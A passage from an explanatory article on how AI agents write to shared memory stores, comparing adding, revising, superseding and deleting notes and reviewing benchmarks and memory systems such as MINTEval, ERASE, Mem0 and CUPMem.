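# Why AI agents add to shared knowledge bases more often than they revise them

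## How agents write to a shared store, and what append-only means

AI agents increasingly keep notes that outlast the task at hand. A coding agent records how to run a project's tests, or a support agent records a customer's preferences, and other agents and people later read those notes and act on them. When the facts change, an agent often adds a new note and leaves the old one in place, so the collection grows and part of it is no longer true.

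A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a request to search the web, run a command or edit a file. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into fetching context from memory, planning, using a tool and observing the result.

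The model reads only what the harness puts in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In the hosted agent service of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up is lost at the end, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) points out that retraining the model to carry lessons forward is rarely feasible for every user, task and correction. What an agent learns after release therefore often depends on what it writes down.

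### The memory cycle

A store is any body of written notes that outlasts one task and that an agent or a person reads later. A note is one entry in it, which may be a single fact, a lesson, a page or a record of a past task. *Agent memory*, a 2026 overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), covers several forms of store: instruction files that hold a project's build commands and conventions, wikis whose linked pages a language model maintains, and databases of facts that software extracts from conversations.

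Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that gives Claude a directory of files, contains an example of the cycle. A user asks for help with a customer's ticket. Claude lists the directory and finds two files, service guidelines and refund policies. It opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by first name, and uses them to help with the reply. Anthropic's software also gives Claude a standing instruction to record its progress as it works, with the warning that "Your context window might be reset at any moment".

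An agent can list a directory of two files in full, but it needs a search step when a store holds thousands of notes. The usual method converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and gives the model the closest matches. In *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026), the strongest baseline is a common business design in which the search returns the ten closest notes.

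Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, write the cycle as two functions. Let zₜ₋₁ be the store before task t, and qₜ the task. The model acts on Read(zₜ₋₁, qₜ), which is a selection from the store and not the whole of it. When the task ends, the store becomes

zₜ = Update(zₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the record of the task: the request, the steps the agent took and the outcome. The model stays fixed throughout. Whether an agent adds or revises is a question about what Update does to the notes already in z.

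### What changes when others read and write

Once a store is shared, changes no longer arrive in a single order, and an agent regularly reads notes it did not write. It can learn the reasons behind those notes only if the writer recorded them. Anthropic's service, for example, lets several sessions attach the same store and keeps their writes in sync, and people can correct notes by hand. The instruction file for its coding agent, Claude Code, holds rules that Anthropic intends for anyone working on the project.

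Edits can also collide when two agents read the same note and both change it, because the later save overwrites the earlier one. To prevent this, Anthropic's system lets an agent submit a fingerprint of the text it read along with its edit, and rejects the edit if the note has changed since. The agent then has to read the note again and retry. Agents that add separate notes don't have this problem, so they don't need to coordinate.

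Agents can also disagree when none of them is malfunctioning. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, imagine three agents updating a project's approval policy. Agent A reads the authoritative document and records the new approval path. Agent B relies on an outdated note and records the old path as still active. Agent C proposes a Tuesday rollout that overlaps a deployment window the project has already accepted. Voting on an answer would leave no record of which claim won or why, so the next reader would have to settle the same dispute again. Zhou and colleagues instead give each note a status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded) and keep the losing claim visible with its status.

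AAIF reports four failures of shared memory from a study by Margalit and colleagues. Two of them, the spread of stale information and the persistence of contradictions, involve revision. The others are leaks to readers without permission and the loss of any record of where a note came from. A stale note was true when its author wrote it but no longer is. It misleads one agent in a private store but can mislead every later reader of a shared store, including readers who had no part in the change that made it stale.

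### Five operations on one fact

Suppose a company's invoicing service runs on servers in Frankfurt, and a note in the store records this. The company moves the service to Dublin in March, to Stockholm in June and to Paris in September. An agent learns of each move and can do one of five things each time.

The agent can **add** a note with the new region and leave the existing notes unchanged. It can **revise** the existing note, replacing the old region with the new one. It can **merge** the new fact and the old note into a single entry. It can **supersede** the old note, marking it as no longer current but keeping it readable beside the new one. Or it can **delete** the old note.

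| Operation | After the move to Dublin | After the move to Stockholm | After the move to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Frankfurt; Dublin | Frankfurt; Dublin; Stockholm | Frankfurt; Dublin; Stockholm; Paris |
| Revise | Dublin | Stockholm | Paris |
| Merge | One note: Dublin since March, earlier Frankfurt | One note: Stockholm since June, earlier Frankfurt and Dublin | One note: Paris since September, earlier Frankfurt, Dublin and Stockholm |
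| Supersede | Dublin (current); Frankfurt (superseded) | Stockholm (current); Dublin and Frankfurt (superseded) | Paris (current); Stockholm, Dublin and Frankfurt (superseded) |
| Delete | No note on the region | No note on the region | No note on the region |

Deletion alone leaves a gap, so in practice an agent that deletes the old note also adds a new one, and the store ends up looking the same as after a revision. The four notes in the top row are a problem mainly if they have no dates, because a reader then can't tell whether Paris or Frankfurt is current. Revision removes the earlier location, so someone who wants to know in October where the service was running during an outage in April will find only Paris.

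Superseding a note keeps both the old and new answers, and the agent can reverse the change if the store records which note replaced which. Qin and Lu illustrate this with a client's budget. An agent records $30,000, then reads that the client has raised it to $50,000, and a week later the user retracts the raise as an error. If the agent overwrote its first note, the $30,000 is gone. If the store kept both figures without linking them, it has no record that the $50,000 replaced the $30,000. A link between the two notes lets the agent return to the earlier figure.

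Papers use these terms inconsistently, which matters when comparing their results. *Rethinking Memory in AI* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts creating an entry for unseen information as a form of updating, so many additions would count as updates. In *Memanto* (2026), which describes a memory system, "supersede" means replacing the old note, which is closer to revising it. Ai classifies merging as a form of forgetting, alongside deletion. Large-scale merging, in which a model rewrites many notes or task records into fewer, more general ones, is usually called consolidation.

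A conflict between two notes doesn't always call for an edit to the older one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between a newer state replacing an earlier one, a user correcting something that was always wrong, and two statements that hold in different contexts. The move to Dublin is a replacement. If the service had never run in Frankfurt, the Frankfurt note would need correcting, and keeping it as history would preserve a falsehood. If the service runs in Dublin for European customers and in Ohio for American ones, both notes are true and the agent should add the second. A rule that the newest note always takes precedence gets this last case wrong.

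### Settling conflicts on writing or on reading

Write-time reconciliation settles conflicts between old and new information when the new information arrives. The agent that learns of the move to Dublin, for example, finds the Frankfurt note and deals with it then. *Memanto* describes one version, in which the system detects that a new note contradicts an old one and asks the agent whether to replace the old note, keep it, or preserve both and flag them for human review.

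With read-time reconciliation, the store keeps both the Frankfurt and Dublin notes. When someone asks, the reader has to find both and put them in order to work out which is current.

Qin and Lu stress that two choices are separate: when a system determines which value is current, and whether it keeps the old one. A plain archive keeps every value and determines the current one at reading. A store with overwriting does so at writing and loses the old value, while their own system does so at writing and keeps it. Real systems can also do part of this work at writing and part at reading. Ahuja and colleagues follow the rule "preserve at write, resolve at read", yet their software already stamps an old value as expired when a new one arrives. The work left for reading is mostly to determine which company or person the user means, and whether the store supports any answer at all.

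### Three things called append-only

Append-only writing adds new notes without changing or deleting existing ones. The term can describe a design rule, a kind of record-keeping or an agent's habit, and only the habit might be a fault in the agent.

Append-only can be a design rule that engineers choose. Ahuja and colleagues keep a log of events that nobody can alter, and from it they build a graph of facts that they can regenerate at any time. When a fictitious company's revenue goes from $4.8 billion to $5.1 billion, the system appends the new figure and marks the old one as no longer current. A query about current revenue returns $5.1 billion, and a query about revenue before an acquisition can still return $4.8 billion. Qin and Lu also call their graph append-only, although their system relabels old entries while keeping their content. An agent that only adds to such a store is doing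 what its designers asked.

A shared store can let agents and people revise and delete text freely while keeping an append-only history of their changes. In Anthropic's service, every change to a note creates a permanent version, which provides an audit trail and a way to restore earlier text. Wikipedia keeps its revision histories in much the same way. The history only grows, but someone who opens the page sees the latest text.

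Agents also add notes out of habit when neither arrangement applies. An agent that has commands for revising and deleting leaves a stale note in the store and adds another, without labeling the old one as out of date. According to AAIF, memory files gradually collect current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes, duplicates and speculation, and become harder to trust even though they stay readable.

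A reader who looks up the region in October finds Paris under either the design rule or the version history, and can reach the earlier regions in one more step. Under the habit, the same reader finds four notes, with nothing to show which is current. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, call append-only memory insufficient once stored information goes out of date. That objection is fair against the habit, but it applies much less to a store that keeps everything and still shows which value holds now.

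### Insertion share and due edits

An agent's insertion share is the number of notes it adds divided by its total number of write operations (additions, revisions, merges and deletions). In *MINTEval*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted insertions, modifications and deletions in two trained memory systems and found an average insertion share of 76.8%.

A figure like that can't show bias on its own, because it depends on which facts the agent received. Suppose an agent receives ten facts, of which four are new and six change something already in the store. Those six are due edits, because each requires a change to an existing note. If the agent adds all ten as new notes, its insertion share is 100% when it should have been 40%, and it has missed all six due edits. Now suppose another agent receives ten facts that are all new, adds nine and works the tenth into an existing note. Its insertion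 share is 90% when it should have been 100%, so it shows no bias towards adding.

An agent's share of additions can match the baseline even when the agent performs badly. In the first stream, which has four new facts and six changes, a careless agent might add separate notes for four of the changed facts, correctly revise the notes for the other two, and overwrite four unrelated notes with the new facts. It would then have made four additions and six revisions, matching the 40% baseline, but it would have missed four of its six due edits and destroyed four good notes. So a study needs to measure the share of due edits that the agent missed, and ideally also the number of edits it made where none was due.

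Which edits an agent should make depends on what people will ask of the store. Some of the questions in Lee and colleagues' test are about earlier states, such as which team an article named as champion two versions ago. If the store is to be used for such questions, the agent should supersede the old value rather than delete it. An agent that records a fact the store already holds makes an unnecessary write, which raises its insertion share even though it hasn't missed any change.

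The insertion share also depends on how changes are made and counted. If the invoicing service moves three times, the share is 0% if the agent revises the note each time and 50% if it deletes the old note and adds a new one, though the store ends up the same. If the agent supersedes the old note each time, the share is 50% if labeling the old note counts as a modification and 100% if only the new notes count. File-based stores make additions even harder to distinguish from revisions. For example, Anthropic's memory tool has a command that inserts a line into an existing file. If an agent uses it to write "Region: Paris" beneath three older regions, a count by file would record a revision, although the agent has added a fourth note.

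## How often agents add, revise and delete

In *MINTEval*, Lee and colleagues found that two systems added new notes in an average of 76.8% of their write operations. AtomMem did so in 87.6% and Mem-α in 65.9%. These are the most direct counts of agents' tendency to add, but what they show depends on what the two systems were reading at the time.

### The counts in MINTEval

In the *MINTEval* benchmark, Lee and colleagues give a system a long series of updates about one subject. The system builds a store from these updates, and a separate model then answers questions from that store. A series has 86 updates on average, and the benchmark has about 15,600 questions across four domains. Lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

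| Domain | Material | Series | Average updates | Average tokens | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Short sentences about people moving around and handling objects | 99 | 42 | 300 | 5,656 |
| Dialogue | Six months of conversations with a simulated user | 100 | 142 | 274,000 | 6,905 |
| Wikipedia | Successive revisions of one article | 196 | 99 | 195,000 | 1,492 |
| Git | Successive commits (saved sets of changes) to one code repository | 200 | 61 | 86,000 | 1,578 |

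AtomMem and Mem-α have separate commands for inserting, modifying and deleting notes. Modifications made up 3.7% of AtomMem's operations, and deletions made up the 8.7% that remained after insertions and modifications. In Mem-α, modifications made up 34.1% of operations and insertions made up nearly all the rest. Mem-α therefore almost never deleted notes, and old ones generally stayed in its store unless the system overwrote them.

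Insertions made up 87.6% of AtomMem's changes, and few of them could have been revisions carried out by deleting a note and adding another. Deletions made up only 8.7%, so even if every deletion was part of such a replacement, plain additions would still account for 86% of changes, counting each replacement as one change.

Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. Updates often state a change only implicitly, so the system doesn't connect the new text with the note it affects. The systems also work on large chunks of text, where small changes are easy to miss, and save those changes as new information. Both causes are plausible for the Wikipedia material, where a chunk is an entire revision of the article and the change may be a single number. They fit state tracking less well, because both systems also leaned heavily towards insertion there, even though the updates are short and mostly explicit.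 No experiment tested either cause directly, since the one on chunk size measured accuracy in a different system.

More importantly, Lee and colleagues didn't count how many edits were needed. Revision histories should require many, but each Wikipedia revision arrives as a full copy of the article. Most of its text therefore repeats what the system has already read, and some insertions may be duplicates rather than missed changes.

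About 15% of the questions ask only for the latest value, such as how many floors a building has. More than two thirds ask for an earlier value, or for the order or number of changes, so keeping the old value was often the right choice here.

The two systems are also a narrow sample. AtomMem runs on Qwen3-8B and Mem-α on Qwen3-4B, open models with about eight and four billion parameters, small by current standards. Both were trained specifically to manage a store, so the counts may reflect that training more than any general tendency of language models. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, rewarded their model for answering questions correctly after it had read 200 documents, most of them irrelevant. They write that the facts in these tasks mostly don't conflict. Adding is nearly always correct on such material, so a model trained on it would have had little practice at spotting a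 changed fact.

Even so, Huo and colleagues report that updates and deletions became more frequent during training, although creations still far outnumbered updates. Accuracy fell by 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points when they removed the update command, and by 0.2 to 1.3 points when they removed deletion. When they capped the number of notes, the command frequencies followed different trends, and updating and deleting became more important. AtomMem's insertion share therefore depends partly on the task and on how many notes the store can hold.

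### Other systems and newer models

Few such counts exist for other systems, partly because many designs don't let the agent choose between adding and revising. MemAgent, for example, which Lee and colleagues also tested, rewrites its memory after every chunk.

Mem0, a memory layer for agents, lets a model choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing with each candidate fact. But the name of an operation doesn't always match what happened in the store. *StaleBench* (2026) describes tests of Mem0 and three other mechanisms on the same streams of facts. With one small model making the decisions, an "update" in Mem0 could attach a new label to a note and leave the outdated text in place. That version of Mem0 scored 34 points higher when judged by its labels than when judged by the text of its notes. With another model, GLM-4.6, Mem0 did rewrite the text and the two scores agreed, but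 a count of operations would have recorded updates in both cases.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative results on recent models, though they only partly fit the pattern of adding more often than revising. It tests 20 models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Each model follows a long series of generated conversations between a user and an assistant. Human reviewers have checked a list of the notes that should be added or deleted for each session. When a fact changes, the model should delete the old note and add a new one, but when a fact simply stops being true, it should only delete the note.

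When the models built their own stores, they recorded too few notes. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, captured 15% of the notes they should have taken, and proprietary models captured 18%. The finished stores typically held about 75 notes, compared with about 324 in the reference version. A store can therefore be much too small even when an agent mostly adds to it.

In a separate test, Tao and colleagues gave each model the correct store and the correct new notes, and asked what to add and delete. The models deleted notes readily but usually picked the wrong ones. Open-weight models got 84% of their deletions wrong, and proprietary models got 78% wrong. The scoring is strict, because a deletion counts as correct only if it matches the exact note on the reviewers' list.

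The models also missed many of the deletions they should have made. Tao and colleagues don't give that rate directly, but they report a combined score for precision (the share of deletions that were correct) and recall (the share of due deletions that the model found). The group averages imply a recall of roughly a third for open-weight models and a little under half for proprietary ones. This estimate is rough and assumes that both published figures cover the same sessions.

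So recent models don't seem to avoid deleting in general. But Tao and colleagues asked for deletions explicitly, in a step with no other work to do and with the old notes in view. An agent in the middle of a task isn't asked to delete anything, and it may never look up the outdated note. A model that gets four out of five deletions wrong might also do less damage by only adding.

Coding agents that work without such a prompt seem to delete very little. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compares people with Claude, Gemini and Codex agents in nine repositories of mathematical proofs. People were 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to remove a definition. Definitions in code differ from notes, though, and removing one can break whatever depends on it.

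### Edit histories of instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md provide a much longer record, because a project's version control system keeps every change to them.

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, and about 10,700 commits that changed them. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three kinds of file. These counts appear to include the commit that created each file, which can only add text, so they probably overstate the imbalance in later maintenance.

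Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also labeled by hand 100 commits made after the files were created. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and at most 19 removed any (a commit could do more than one). One change made a needed correction to a setup command, from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. Revision is fairly common in these files, but deletion is rare.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in the ten most frequently edited of 155 AGENTS.md files. Of 169 commits, 78 added instructions to existing sections, 59 modified instructions and 23 removed them. Additions outnumbered removals by a larger ratio for whole sections, with 26 commits adding them and 2 removing them.

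Half of the 155 files had never changed. These files contribute nothing to a count of additions and deletions, but they may still be full of stale instructions. Edits that were needed but never made matter most here, and edit histories don't record them.

In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted the section headings that 943 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) added to or deleted from 448 files. They sorted the headings into 16 categories, and additions outnumbered deletions in every one. The table shows eight of these categories.

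| Category | Headings added | Headings deleted | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, run and install | 959 | 239 | 80% |
| Rules on what to do and avoid | 685 | 145 | 83% |
| Tooling and agent configuration | 383 | 149 | 72% |
| Repository structure | 336 | 78 | 81% |
| Architecture and design | 329 | 87 | 79% |
| Git and pull request conventions | 309 | 51 | 86% |
| Domain models | 156 | 64 | 71% |
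| Security and secrets | 116 | 18 | 87% |
| All 16 categories | 4,297 | 1,099 | 80% |

Tooling has one of the lowest shares of additions, perhaps because projects replace their tools more often than their security rules. Headings are a crude measure, however, because renaming a section counts as one addition and one deletion, and rewriting the text beneath a heading doesn't count at all. If some of the pull requests created a file, they added all of its headings at once.

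Shanto and colleagues also measured the share of changed lines in a typical update that were deletions. The median was zero for AGENTS.md and Copilot files and 1.4% for CLAUDE.md, but 40% for .cursorrules, the format of the Cursor code editor. The .cursorrules files are a clear exception to the pattern, although they made up only 65 of the 3,387 files in the collection.

Growth can also be slow. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 Skills whose text had changed. Skills are instruction files that an agent loads when it needs a particular procedure. By the end, 60% were longer and 24% were shorter. The median Skill had gained 18 words, while the average first version had 928. Some of the deletions were maintenance that a store needs. In a hand-checked sample of 64 deleted rules, 27 were duplicates and 24 were rules that the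 maintainers had replaced.

People write many of these edits, so the histories are limited evidence about agents. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or a bot on 37.6% of the commits that revised a Skill. A signature shows that an agent took part, but a person may have dictated the change, and a person may also commit an agent's text without any signature. Shanto and colleagues drew their edits from a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted, so agents probably had a larger part in those. None of the four studies compares agents' additions and deletions with people's. Wang and colleagues have the signatures and the text of each change, so their data would allow at least a first comparison.

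The histories share a second limit with *MINTEval*, because nobody knows how many edits were due in either. The closest thing to a count of missed edits comes from Shanto and colleagues, who compared 386 pairs of sections, each pair covering the same topic in two files of the same repository. In 62 pairs (16.1%), the guidance differed enough that an agent might act differently depending on which file it read. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md tells them to use Biome. Someone may have switched tools and updated only one file, but the difference could also be deliberate. Half of the 386 pairs applied to different parts of their repository, where different rules may be appropriate.

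### What a decisive measurement would look like

A decisive test needs a stream of information with every due edit labeled in advance. *HaluMem* (2025) sorts outcomes into correct, wrong and missed updates, which is a suitable way to score such a test. Its omission rate is the share of due updates that were missed.

The test should run several models, including frontier ones, in a single harness, so that differences between tools aren't mistaken for differences between models. Each model would have commands to add, revise, supersede and delete. The updates should come up during ordinary tasks, without the separate request to update the store that Tao and colleagues used. A group of people doing the same tasks with the same commands would show whether the habit is specific to agents. Scoring should be based on the text left in the store rather than the names of the operations, given what happened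 with Mem0.

Some items in the stream should look like changes but not justify a revision. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) proposes scoring whether a system had enough evidence when it deleted an earlier note. If a colleague mentions that the invoicing service might move to Madrid, the note that places it in Paris should stay. Without such items, an agent could reach an omission rate of zero by overwriting everything that looks related.

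Varying the number of due edits would also help. A test could use three streams of 100 facts, with 20, 50 and 80 due edits, and count each replacement as one edit however the agent carries it out. An agent that handles every fact correctly would have insertion shares of 80%, 50% and 20%. If an agent's share stays near 88% in all three, it is adding notes regardless of what it reads. If the share falls as it should but the omission rate stays high, the agent is making edits but failing to find the right notes.

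## The case for revising and deleting as notes are written

In write-time reconciliation, an agent that learns of a change finds every note the change affects, and revises, supersedes or deletes each one before moving on. On one view, agents should work this way, and a missed edit is a fault even when the agent has recorded the new fact perfectly.

### The argument

A reader usually sees only the few notes that best match its question, whether or not they are still true. Qin and Lu give the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best 5 km time is 27:12, and months later mentions a new best of 25:50 in passing. A search for the runner's best time tends to return the older statement, because it gives the value plainly and so matches the question better.

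A stale note also looks just like a current one. "The invoicing service runs in Frankfurt" reads the same after the service has moved. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined a memory system called LightMem that often left old and new evidence side by side. When they asked whether an old fact still held, the old note ranked first in 88% of searches and the new one in 5%, partly because the question named the old fact. With requests that mentioned neither fact, the old note ranked first in 26% and the new one in 20%.

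The writer is in a better position because it is reading the new evidence and knows that this evidence arrived last. Qin and Lu tested how much that matters, using reports of household objects moving between locations. One version of their system kept a current location for each object and updated it with every report. Another stored all the reports and gave the reader the ten that best matched the question. The table shows how often each version gave the right location.

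| Moves per object | Settled at writing | Ten closest reports | Ten closest, numbered by arrival | All the object's reports, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The search nearly always found the right reports, so the reader failed at putting them in order. The reader was a small model with four billion parameters, and a stronger one might order numbered reports correctly. Working out an object's location when the notes were written also had no advantage if the object moved only once. When the single report described the move indirectly, reading the original text did slightly better (96.4% against 92.9%).

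Resolving a conflict when a note is written also saves later readers from repeating the work. Otherwise each reader has to resolve it again, and two readers may do so differently. The repeated work adds up when an answer depends on several facts. In another of Qin and Lu's tests, a store of numbered facts gave the right answer to 94% of questions about a single fact but only 14% of questions that chained facts together. A store with one current value per fact scored 95% and 41%, respectively.

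Resolving conflicts between old and new facts can be very simple when updates are clear. In *TEPA* (2026), a memory system that withdraws outdated facts answered 89% of single-fact questions correctly, compared with 63% without the withdrawal step and 58% for an append-only store. Simply replacing the earlier value with the latest one also achieved 89%.

### ERASE: checking old facts against each new document

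Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE that edits a store of short factual sentences whenever a document arrives. Each fact has a history of the dates on which the system judged it true or false. ERASE works in four steps:

1. It searches the store for facts similar to the new document.
2. For each fact it finds, a model decides whether the document makes the fact more likely, makes it less likely or doesn't affect it.
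3. The model tries to rewrite each fact that has become less likely into a true one, using the document and the facts that still hold. If it can't, the fact stays in the store, marked false from that date.
4. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

Suppose the invoicing service moves from Frankfurt to Dublin, and the store contains these notes:

- The invoicing service runs in Frankfurt.
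- For invoicing outages, call the Frankfurt operations team.
- The Dublin operations team handles outages for every service in Dublin.

An announcement of the move arrives but doesn't mention outages. If the search returns all three notes, the model should recognize that the region note is false and change the region to Dublin. It should also infer that the Frankfurt team no longer handles invoicing outages. The note about the Dublin team is still true, so the model can use it to rewrite the outage note as "For invoicing outages, call the Dublin operations team." Step 4 extracts facts from the announcement separately, so it may then add the new region a second time.

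If the search returns only the region note, the store will have the right region but the wrong team. Checking the region won't reveal the error, which will go unnoticed until the next outage.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on news articles and generated conversations, using Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B, which are weak models by current standards. They compared it with a store that extracts the same kind of facts but never edits them. When a fact changed once and the conversation stated the change directly, editing raised accuracy from 51.5% to 59.1% with Mixtral and from 62.6% to 65.3% with Llama. When the system had to infer the change, as with the outage note, the gains were 2.1 and 0.1 points, too small to count as an improvement.

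### The original Mem0 pipeline

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies the same idea to conversations. One model call reads the latest exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping. The system finds the ten most similar notes for each fact. A second call compares them with the fact and picks an operation: add the fact if the store has no equivalent, update a note that the fact complements, delete a note that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

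In the published pseudocode, the delete branch removes the contradicted note but doesn't add the new fact. If implemented literally, it would delete the Frankfurt note after the move to Dublin and leave the store with no region. An implementation can avoid this by also adding the new fact. A graph-based variant of Mem0 keeps outdated relations but marks them as invalid, so it can still handle questions about the past.

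Chhikara and colleagues compared Mem0 with other memory systems but not with a version of Mem0 that only adds notes, so their scores can't show how much the update step contributes. Mem0's developers later reversed this part of the design.

### CUPMem and cascading invalidation

ERASE and Mem0 search for old notes that resemble the new information, but a change can also affect notes that don't resemble it. Chao and colleagues describe a user who asks for gear for a daily bike ride to work, and months later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. Neither message refers to the other, yet the assistant should stop planning commutes by bike. This is an example of cascading invalidation, in which a change to one fact makes the notes that depended on it unreliable.

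Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem to catch such cases. It sorts notes about a user into ten fixed areas, such as health and mobility or routine and transport, each with several slots. After a new conversation, it extracts statements about the user's current situation and updates the matching slots. It then gathers older notes that the change may have undermined. It takes these from the areas the new information directly concerns, which for the broken leg is health, and from areas a model predicts the change will affect, which should include transport. As a fallback, it runs a limited search of the remaining notes.

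A model then judges whether to keep each candidate, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The last option suits the broken leg, which rules out cycling but leaves unknown how the user now gets to work. CUPMem archives stale notes instead of deleting them. If someone later asks for a maintenance plan for the user's daily ride, the system checks these labels and rejects the assumption that the user still cycles.

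CUPMem passed 68% of the tests in Chao and colleagues' benchmark, against 8.7% for the same model reading the conversation history directly. However, the same team designed both the system and the benchmark. CUPMem also changes how the model reads notes, so the gain isn't due to writing alone. The system is further limited by its fixed areas, which describe a person's life and have no slot for a server region.

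An alternative is to record which notes depend on which. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each note to the claims it supports and the decisions that use those claims. When a hotel sells out, their system supersedes the earlier note about the hotel, flags the claim that depended on it for checking, and keeps the resulting decision only as history. A similar note that doesn't depend on the hotel stays current. In the invoicing example, a link from the region note to the outage note would let the system flag the outage note even if the two notes shared no words.

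The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason no longer held. The test cases included PACMI's links, but an agent would have to infer them from ordinary text. Following the links also made little difference to the answers, since errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions without that step, which could be chance.

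### Finding the old note and recognizing the conflict

An agent can't resolve a conflict while writing a note unless it finds the old one. When Li and colleagues examined a sample of ERASE's errors by hand, the most common cause was a failure to retrieve all the facts that needed editing. A system that finds the old note may still not update it. As new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged only 3.3% of those notes to need an update, so it caught about 2% of the conflicts. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, Mem0 replaced the old value in 12 of 140 cases. LightMem and Mem0 both ran on small models, but these results show that a store designed for revision can end up append-only in practice.

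Defenders of write-time reconciliation can reply that readers have to find the same notes, and have to search again for every question. They can also point to CUPMem's wider search and PACMI's links as ways to find more of them. The reply has some merit, but a reader already knows the question, while a writer has to anticipate which old notes will matter.

Qin and Lu favor resolving conflicts as notes are written, but the opposite approach did better in their own test on realistic chat histories, which used 78 questions about facts that had changed.

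| Method | Correct answers | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Settle at writing, small model | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| Settle at writing, larger model extracting facts | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| Read the original messages | 69.2% | 24.1% |
| Read the messages and drop outdated ones | 65.4% | 9.3% |

The small model missed changes that users mentioned in passing. In one case, an aside about looking forward to owning a home changed an amount from $350,000 to $400,000, and the model recorded neither figure. The larger model recorded both, but it gave the same attribute different names. It spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 entries, so an update seldom reached the entry it should have replaced. An agent that records server moves may find this easier because it can use the same name for the service each time.

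### The cost of checking every new note

Checking old notes takes extra model calls. In conversation tests by Li and colleagues, ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to add a piece of conversation and about 1,700 to answer a question. They argue that this matters little because questions far outnumber new documents, and cite 8.5 billion Google searches a day against 252,000 new websites. At that ratio, about 34,000 searches for each new site, writing would account for a negligible share of the tokens used.

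Few agents' stores have a ratio close to that. At ERASE's prices, writing costs more than answering when a store gets fewer than about 25 questions per addition. A private store that an agent updates after every task could easily get fewer. The economic case is stronger for a shared store, because many agents benefit from a check that one of them runs.

### When the edit is wrong

The most serious objection is that the agent may remove something true, since the models in Tao and colleagues' test often deleted the wrong note. Some notes also look outdated but are still needed. When Qin and Lu hid every message that a later one seemed to replace, accuracy on questions that combine several values, such as how many films a user has watched, fell from 29.3% to 15.2%. They hid the messages only from the reader, so the loss was temporary, but deleting them would have made it permanent.

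Qin and Lu also tested recovery from a false update. A report wrongly placed an object in a new location, and a later message retracted the report without repeating the original location. Their system recovered the original in every case when it had kept the old value, and in none when it hadn't. Graphiti, another memory system, also kept the old value but never recovered it, because it had no operation for making an invalidated value current again.

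The best reply is to decide when the new note is written, but to mark the old note as superseded instead of deleting it. CUPMem does this, and so does ERASE when it marks a fact false, though its rewrites replace the old text. An agent can also postpone the decision when the evidence is too weak. When Qin and Lu gave their system two conflicting reports of an object's location, it recorded a dispute until a later check resolved it. After that check, the system gave the right location 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for one that stored the reports without linking them.

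Superseding a note makes a mistake reversible, but someone still has to notice the mistake. In the recovery test, a retraction always arrived. Without one, readers keep getting a single wrong value with no sign of a conflict, because the true note is marked as superseded and a search for current facts won't return it.

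## The case for keeping everything and settling conflicts on reading

An agent that never edits old notes can't lose a true one to a mistaken edit. Some developers conclude that agents should only add notes, that the store should keep every note with its date and source, and that the reader should work out which one answers the question. On this view, an agent that adds a note about Paris and leaves the Frankfurt note in place has done its job, provided readers can tell which is current.

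### The argument

Leaving a stale note in place and deleting a true one are both mistakes, but a later agent can repair only the first. *StaleBench* tests a reimplementation of ERASE, the system that checks old facts against each new document, on 150 changing facts, such as which team an athlete plays for. When a 14-billion-parameter model made the decisions, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13% of the facts, a search afterwards returned no version, old or new. A stronger model, GLM-4.6, did much better, and a reader using its store answered 98% of the questions correctly. Stronger models therefore reduce the risk of wrong deletions, but they can't recover facts that have already been deleted.

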